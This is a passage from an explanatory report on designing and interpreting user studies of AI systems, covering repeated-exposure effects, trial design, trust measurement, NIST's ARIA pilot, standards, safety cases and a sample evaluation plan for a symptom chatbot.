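Results also depend on how much practice participants have had with the AI. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, said that participants often use the AI less than researchers expect. For example, novices may not know that they can upload photos of their laboratory experiment and ask what went wrong. Some practitioners said that participants can also use the AI too much. Training everyone first makes sense if the study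 is meant to measure how much the AI could help a determined person, but the result will then overstate what untrained people would achieve with it today.

### When one case affects the next

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects for people who make many decisions with an AI's help. Suppose we compare four groups of doctors after a month. Those who have never had the AI are right in 70% of cases, and those who get it for the first time that day are right in 80%. Those who have had it all month are right in 76%, and those who had it all month but lose it that day are right in 66%.

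| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| immediate | AI for the first time, against never | 80 − 70 = +10 points |
| habituation | AI all along, against AI for the first time | 76 − 80 = −4 points |
| global | AI all along, against never | 76 − 70 = +6 points |
| skilling | AI all along but not today, against never | 66 − 70 = −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. A one-day study of these doctors would show roughly the 10-point gain, but a hospital that adopted the AI would gain only 6 points, and its doctors would perform worse than before whenever the system was down. The Turkish students who did worse on an exam after practising with a chatbot showed a negative skilling effect.

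Of the 274 randomised trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. One common design, which METR also used for its developers, decides case by case whether a person gets help. This is efficient, but each person's unassisted cases come after assisted ones, and nobody gets the continuous exposure that they would have in ordinary use. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting bias for several patterns of behaviour. If people follow the AI more often as they get used to it, the bias in a long trial is

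$$\text{bias} = -(1-p)(2\mu - 1)\beta$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases with help, $\mu$ is how often the AI is right, and $\beta$ is how much continuous exposure raises the probability that a person agrees with it. With $p$ = 0.5, $\mu$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.2, the trial understates the AI's benefit by 8 percentage points, because the AI is usually right and following it more often makes people more accurate on average. If people instead start to ignore the AI after seeing its mistakes, the same design overstates the benefit.

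Randomising each person to always or never have the AI avoids this bias and gives the global effect, but not the other three. To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always have the AI, some never do, some gain it at staggered times and others lose it at staggered times. Its estimates are less precise because fewer people contribute to each comparison. In one set of simulations in which people came to follow the AI more often, the new design needed more than about 830 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than the case-by-case design when $\beta$ = 0.1, and about 175 when $\beta$ = 0.2.

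The formulas assume an algorithm that gives one recommendation per case and never changes. The four questions also apply to a chatbot, but the numbers don't carry over, because a chatbot writes free text that depends on what the user types, and it may adapt to the user.

### Rules for randomised trials, and where AI makes them harder

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines adapted from practice in fields such as medicine and psychology, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of language models, and judged which of the interviewees' difficulties are specific to this technology.

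Choosing a control group is harder for an AI study than for a drug trial because there is no equivalent of a placebo. People without the AI use other tools, which may also contain AI. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot. Under the guidelines, researchers should justify what the control group gets and give both groups the same interface apart from the AI, so that the effect of a better interface isn't mistaken for a benefit of the AI.

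Keeping the groups apart is also harder than in a drug trial, because patients can rarely obtain the drug elsewhere, while anyone in an AI trial can open a chatbot on their phone. Suppose using an AI raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses one. The control group's success rate rises to 45%, and the apparent effect shrinks from 20 points to 15. Participants may also pass AI-written templates to colleagues in the other group, so it is better to randomise whole teams when this could happen. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or letting them admit to cheating afterwards without penalty.

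Researchers usually can't blind participants, meaning hide which group they are in, because participants can see whether they are talking to an AI. Those working without the AI may get discouraged and do worse, which makes the AI look better, or try harder to show they can do well without it, which makes the AI look worse. Researchers can still hide the groups from the people who grade the results.

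Preregistration is no harder for user studies of AI than for medical studies. Researchers publish their main outcome and analysis before they collect data, so that they can't choose the most flattering result afterwards. If a study tests 12 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and the AI affects none of them, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant. The guidelines also recommend a threshold of 0.5% for new claims, which requires about 70% more participants than the 5% threshold for the same power.

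Romero-Severson and colleagues disagree with this emphasis. After piloting their laboratory task, they concluded that seeking statistical power makes no sense in uplift studies, and that researchers should describe in detail how an AI changes what people do. That is good advice for a study of ten people, and descriptions can reveal mechanisms that can't be seen in an average. But a developer deciding whether a model exceeds a risk limit needs an estimate with a margin of error.

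Unlike a pill, an AI can change during a trial without any announcement. Paskov and colleagues consider this the difficulty most specific to language models. While preparing a cybersecurity study, one interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name was the same and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all users at once, the comparison between groups can stay fair, but the result combines the effects of two versions. If it reaches only some users, people in the same group are using different AIs.

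Researchers should therefore fix the model version where they can, and record it along with the dates, instructions, settings and tools. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, audited 40 hand-picked publications and found that only seven identified the model precisely. Writing only "ChatGPT" is not enough, because OpenAI can change the model behind that name.

### Asking about trust again and again

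If behaviour changes with practice, a single questionnaire at the end of a study can miss when and why trust changed. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates trust after every answer. In a feasibility study, 15 people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps in total. At each step, they accepted or rejected the answer and rated its reliability and predictability, their own confidence and how critical the task was. The software converted these responses into a trust score from 0 to 1 and compared it with a second score for the system's trustworthiness. If the two differed by more than a set amount, it reported over-trust or under-trust.

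A hidden researcher sometimes made the answers worse on purpose. In 16 of 25 such cases, the participant's trust score did not change. This suggests that people often overlook a drop in quality, but it could also mean that the flaws were too small to matter. The trustworthiness score can't show which explanation is right, because the researcher based it on their judgment of each intervention rather than on a measurement of the answers.

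Its starting value was also arbitrary. Ding and colleagues set it to 0.925, the model's score on the MMLU benchmark, whereas participants' trust scores started between 0.54 and 0.75, so every participant was classified as under-trusting at the start of the session. The trust score is also flawed. Accepting or rejecting the answer accounts for about 85% of its weight at each step, so it mostly measures reliance and hardly changes when a person accepts an answer with growing doubts.

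Asking participants for repeated ratings may also change how they judge and use the AI. Someone who has to rate the reliability of every answer has a reason to look for errors she would otherwise have ignored. In this study, participants could also see both scores and any warnings as they worked, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these displays from those of the chatbot's behaviour. A simple way to test whether the questions themselves have an effect would be to question a random half of participants at every step and the other half only at the end, then compare how the two groups rely on the AI.

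### What is left when the model is gone

Most published results concern models that already have a successor. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, analysed 1,845 evaluations of language models. Of the 2026 evaluations whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Companies also withdraw old models altogether, which prevents anyone from repeating studies that used them, a problem described in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026).

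An old result still holds for the system tested, but how well it applies to current systems depends on the claim. Iacono proposes that scores, rankings and statements about what AI can't do go out of date fastest, that patterns of error may outlast the scores, and that findings about people often last longest. This ordering is plausible, but nobody has validated it. For example, METR's estimate of how much AI slowed developers is out of date, but its finding that they misjudged their own speed may well hold with better models.

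Findings about people can become outdated too if they depend on the design of the product. For example, people may describe their illness as badly as before, but the symptoms they leave out do less harm if the chatbot asks good questions. It is therefore worth identifying what change would make an old finding false, and testing for that change on a current model. In Iacono's audit, only three of the 40 publications clearly included a rerun of any of their tests on a successor model.

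### Are human trials too slow to guide releases?

Some developers would conclude that trials with people are a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. Paskov and colleagues report that rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years, and that even the research question can change before they finish. One interviewee described reviewers who ask for results with another model, which would require recruiting new participants.

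Among the journal articles in Gabashvili's analysis that had usable records and appeared after the model they studied had a successor, 80.6% reached the journal after the successor's release. Most of the delay therefore came before submission, while researchers were choosing a model, collecting data and writing, so faster journals would not solve the problem.

Standing panels can shorten recruitment. The survey company Prolific reports having over 200,000 verified participants in 45 countries (*Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations*). Reusable protocols can also reduce preparation time. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) describes a tool that turns a published study into a package that researchers can run with simulated participants. The tool took 10 to 30 minutes per study, plus about 20 minutes for a person to review the result. A simulated run could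 expose a confusing instruction before researchers pay for human data.

Both remedies save time but make a study less realistic, because a panel of experienced survey-takers is even less like a hospital's staff. Neither can speed up an effect that takes six months to develop. A phased release is more promising. Companies often give a new product to some users before others, and if they chose the order at random, they would get a trial with real users and real stakes at little extra cost. If they start with paying customers instead, differences between the groups may have nothing to do with the AI.

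Developers can't run a full trial before every update. But a trial that takes a year can still inform decisions that outlast a model, such as whether a medical chatbot should interview its users or whether a hospital should let doctors see the AI's opinion before forming their own.

### What to check before believing a headline number

A study might report that "AI makes people 30% more accurate". Before relying on such a number, a reader should be able to answer these questions:

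- Who took part, and did they have any experience of the task or anything to lose?
- Is the effect that of being offered the AI or of using it, and how much practice did people have?
- What did the comparison group use, and could they have used AI secretly?
- Was the AI real, and which version was it, with which settings and on what dates?
- Did the researchers choose this outcome before they saw the data, and does it measure accuracy, behaviour or only opinion?
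- How wide is the confidence interval, and is it 30% or 30 percentage points?
- Which part of the finding would survive a better model?

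## How can user studies, benchmarks and field data be combined?

Suppose the company behind the symptom chatbot has a benchmark score of 99% on emergencies, a trial with 1,600 people and the records of a million conversations. These results measure different things, so the company can't simply average them. It can instead trace, step by step, what happens to a person with an emergency, and use each kind of evidence for the step it measures best.

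### A pass at one layer doesn't carry over to the next

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides safety tests into three layers. Capability tests examine the system on its own, for example how often it states falsehoods. Human interaction tests examine whether people who use the system believe those falsehoods. Systemic impact tests examine wider effects, such as whether the public loses trust in shared sources of information. The idea comes from safety engineering, where engineers commonly used to assess each component separately and treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole. That method fails when people and software interact in many ways, because harm can depend on the interaction.

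A small calculation shows what this means for the chatbot. Let $m$ be the share of emergencies that it misses, $f$ the share of people who stay at home when it wrongly tells them to, and $u$ the share who stay at home although it told them to go to hospital. The share of people with an emergency who stay at home is then

$$h = m f + (1 - m)\,u$$

If 1% of a million conversations concern an emergency, there are 10,000 emergencies. With $m$ = 1%, the chatbot misses 100 of them, and with $f$ = 60%, 60 of those people stay at home. With $u$ = 5%, another 495 stay at home after correct advice, perhaps because they misread it or didn't believe it. Halving the chatbot's miss rate would help about 28 people, while halving $u$ would help about 248. A company that looked only at its benchmark would probably work on the miss rate, even though reducing $u$ could help more people.

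The benchmark gives $m$, user studies give $f$ and $u$, field data give the number of emergencies, and a control group shows how many people would have stayed home anyway.

None of this covers the third layer. If the chatbot also sends 2% of the other 990,000 users to hospital needlessly, hospitals get 19,800 extra visits. Participants in a user study would see only a cautious chatbot, so the company would need data from hospitals to notice the longer queues.

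Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind stress that the layers have no fixed order and that evaluators can work on all three at once. In October 2023, they surveyed existing safety evaluations of generative AI and found that most tested capability and few tested human interaction or systemic impact.

### NIST's attempt to test all sides of a system

NIST's ARIA programme is one of the few attempts to combine tests of a model with tests of people using it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to plan a trip, to plan a meal around dietary restrictions, and to discuss a TV series without spoilers. They were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. For instance, an application that reveals a plot twist might also reveal private data.

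The pilot tested applications in three ways. In model testing, evaluators submitted fixed prompts, such as a request for July 4th hamburgers for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used the applications for their own purposes. The red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires, and annotators judged the conversations from all three kinds of test.

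Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combined these judgments into an index called CoRIx, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for more risk. For each kind of test, NIST averaged the answers to each question, then the questions, and then the scores from annotators and users, with medians in place of some means in field testing. The overall score is the worst of the three results. NIST (2025) published scores for three of the applications:

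| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| travel planner | 0.72 | **2.88** | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | **4.29** | 4.29 |
| meal planner | **6.30** | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each had a different task. But comparing one application's results across the three tests is useful, since each application scored worst in a different test. The TV application did fairly well on fixed prompts, but field testers found its answers unhelpful and incomplete.

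The meal planner shows the opposite pattern. Annotators gave it 6.30 for its answers to the fixed prompts, while field testers' own ratings came to only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations: users missed faults that annotators noticed, the model handles isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts don't resemble real use. The third is plausible, since all eight prompts concerned hamburgers and hot dogs, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better". The pilot can't show which explanation is right. That would require annotators and users to rate the same conversations, as doctors and patients did in Google's study of visit preparation.

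The scores are also imprecise. Only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers supplied ratings, and Greenberg and colleagues advise against ranking models until the method accounts for uncertainty. Taking the worst of three noisy scores adds to the problem because it tends to make an application look worse than it is. If an application's true score were 3 in every test and each measured score had a standard error of 1, the worst of the three would average about 3.85.

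Greenberg and colleagues report three problems that recurred across the applications: unnatural dialogue, superfluous content and broken rules. The evidence for superfluous content looks doubtful, because annotators' scores for it in field testing were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. A travel planner, a TV guide and a meal planner are unlikely to have this problem to the same degree, so the scores may reflect the annotation method more than the applications.

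NIST also asked field testers whether they trusted the application and could rely on it, but left both answers out of the index, which seems right for a score of validity and reliability.

Since the pilot, ARIA has focused more on helping organisations test their own systems, which is how NIST (2026) described the programme in March. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October 6, also gives organisations a method for building their own assessments. ARIA doesn't certify anything, so a company can't present a CoRIx score as official approval.

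### What standards and the law ask for

International standards also distinguish a product's own properties from the effects of using it. ISO/IEC 25019, a software quality standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), covers quality in use, meaning the effects on users and other affected people in a specified context. According to arc42, a reference site for software architects, quality in use has three main characteristics: beneficialness, freedom from risk, and acceptability, which is how favourably people respond. A satisfaction survey is therefore evidence about acceptability, but assessing the other two requires data on what happened to people. The context must be specified because a chatbot that is good enough for students with colds may be dangerous for people on chemotherapy.

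A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25059, extends the family to AI. It adds properties such as user controllability, robustness and the ability to intervene, and includes the mitigation of societal and ethical risks in quality in use. It also changes the definition of correctness because, as arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* quotes, AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". ISO/IEC members are reviewing a draft second edition, and a revised set of measures for these qualities is still under development. The standards are a useful list of what to consider, but the company still has to decide what level of quality is acceptable.

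Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

The Act sets no metric for this. A warning on the screen might make overseers aware of automation bias without changing what they do, so an experiment that measures how often they follow wrong advice would be much better evidence than the warning itself. The duty does little for a patient who uses the chatbot alone at home at night, because nobody is there to review its advice as a nurse could in a clinic.

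According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. A symptom chatbot could fall into the first group if it counts as an emergency triage system, or the second if it counts as a medical device.

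### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a particular use in a particular setting. Its writer starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

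The overall claim about the chatbot might be that adults with an emergency are less likely to stay at home if they use it. This depends on claims about $m$, $f$, $u$ and what people do without the chatbot. User studies are the main evidence for the last three, but they provide little evidence about $m$ because misses are too rare.

A safety case is more useful than a folder of test results mainly because its author has to state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. If trial participants read their symptoms from a sheet, for example, the author has to argue that frightened patients would describe their own symptoms about as well. A reviewer can then challenge that assumption, and the company can test it with real patients after release.

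The main danger is that people write the argument to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. It had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe to operate, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI company is under similar pressure shortly before a launch, so it should decide in advance which results would count against release and have outsiders review the argument.

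### An evaluation plan for the symptom chatbot

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, likewise has evaluators define success, including how precise the estimates must be, before they choose a method. A plan for the chatbot could look like the following. The thresholds are invented, and a real company would have to justify each one.

| Claim | Metric | Method | Sample | Result against release |
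|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives correct advice | share of cases in which it recommends the level of care that doctors chose | benchmark in patients' own words, with free-text answers that doctors grade | 1,000 different cases | lower 95% limit below 85% |
| People understand it | share who choose the right level of care | randomised trial against whatever people normally use | 800 people per group | no significant gain over the control group |
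| People don't over-trust it | extra share who stay at home after the chatbot wrongly tells them to | experiment with invented symptoms and planted errors, against a group without the chatbot | 400 people per group | upper 95% limit above 15 percentage points |
| It rarely misses emergencies | share of emergencies in which it doesn't recommend emergency care | targeted tests with written cases and simulated patients | 1,000 different emergencies | five or more misses |
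| It stays safe after updates | miss rate, and share of users it sends to emergency care | repeat of the emergency test with new cases, then release to randomly chosen users | 1,000 emergencies, then 15,000 users per version | five or more misses, or an unexplained fall in emergency advice |

The emergency test is meant to show that the miss rate is below 1%. The 95% upper bound is 0.92% with four misses in 1,000 cases and 1.05% with five, so the chatbot can miss at most four. A chatbot with a true miss rate of 0.3% would still fail about 18% of the time. A larger test would make such failures less likely. The company shouldn't keep rerunning the same test until the chatbot passes.

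The trial with 800 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 57% in the share who choose the right level of care. That share depends on both how good the chatbot's advice is and how well people understand it. If the result is disappointing, researchers can read the conversations to see whether the chatbot gave the wrong advice or people didn't act on the right advice.

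The experiment on over-trust needs planted errors because natural ones are too rare. Each participant should have only one conversation, so that the errors don't make people unusually suspicious. Researchers must tell participants afterwards that the advice was wrong. With 400 people per group, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the chatbot passes only if the observed difference is below about 9 points. The company should repeat the experiment with people who have used the chatbot for several months.

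After an update, comparing 15,000 users of each version gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.7% in the share of users the chatbot sends to emergency care. Such a fall doesn't prove that the new version is worse, as it may be sending fewer people to hospital needlessly. Doctors would have to read a sample of the conversations to find out.

Automated monitoring can help with this, but it rarely tracks what happens to users afterwards. In *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, Helmer, Stein and colleagues found 43 metrics for monitoring the trustworthiness of language models in operation. Of these, 28 concern robustness and only nine concern human agency and control. Most of the 43 score the model's text, often with another language model as the judge, and can't show whether a patient went to hospital. To find that out, the company could ask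 a random sample of users for permission to follow up two weeks later or to consult their health records.

### The case for and against a single score

Managers and buyers often want one number at the end of all this. The usual way to get one is a weighted average. Suppose a hospital compares two chatbots on four measures, each from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Weight | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
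| user satisfaction | 30% | 92 | 70 |
| correct advice | 30% | 88 | 88 |
| people understand it | 20% | 95 | 90 |
| emergencies caught | 20% | 80 | 99 |
| **Weighted average** | | **89.0** | **85.2** |

Chatbot A wins, although it misses 20% of emergencies and chatbot B misses 1%. With these weights, ten extra points of satisfaction make up for missing 15 more emergencies in every 100. Hardly anyone would accept that trade if they saw it written down. Chatbot B would win only if the hospital raised the weight on emergencies above a third.

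CoRIx avoids part of this problem by using the worst score from its three tests, so good field results can't offset bad red-teaming results. But it averages scores within each test, where low scores can still offset high ones. In model testing, the TV application scored 5.00 for breaking its rules and 0 for problems with response quality, and its average over all five questions was only 2.29.

There are still good reasons to want an overall score. A hospital has to choose one chatbot out of several, and without a published score it will weigh the results by instinct. People can at least object to explicit weights. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, grants that scores make complicated information comparable and useful for decisions, but warns that managers may take a passing score to mean that the risk is under control. He also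 points to the draft framework's discussion of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a vendor paid according to the weighted average above would have an incentive to make its chatbot more charming.

Leaving the measures uncombined doesn't work either. Greenberg and colleagues define an ordering in which one system counts as better only if it does at least as well on every measure. This ordering needs no weights, but it can't rank chatbots A and B, and with dozens of measures it would rarely rank one real product above another.

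A better solution is to set a minimum for each measure that concerns serious harm, and to use a weighted score only to rank the products that meet every minimum. If the hospital requires a chatbot to catch at least 98% of emergencies, chatbot A is disqualified, however much its users like it.

Setting a separate minimum for each test makes a good product more likely to fail by chance. A chatbot with a 10% chance of failing each of five independent tests has a 41% chance of failing at least one. The company can reduce that risk by testing more cases, and it should set strict minimums only where failure would do serious harm. Satisfaction probably doesn't need a strict minimum, because people who dislike a chatbot can stop using it.
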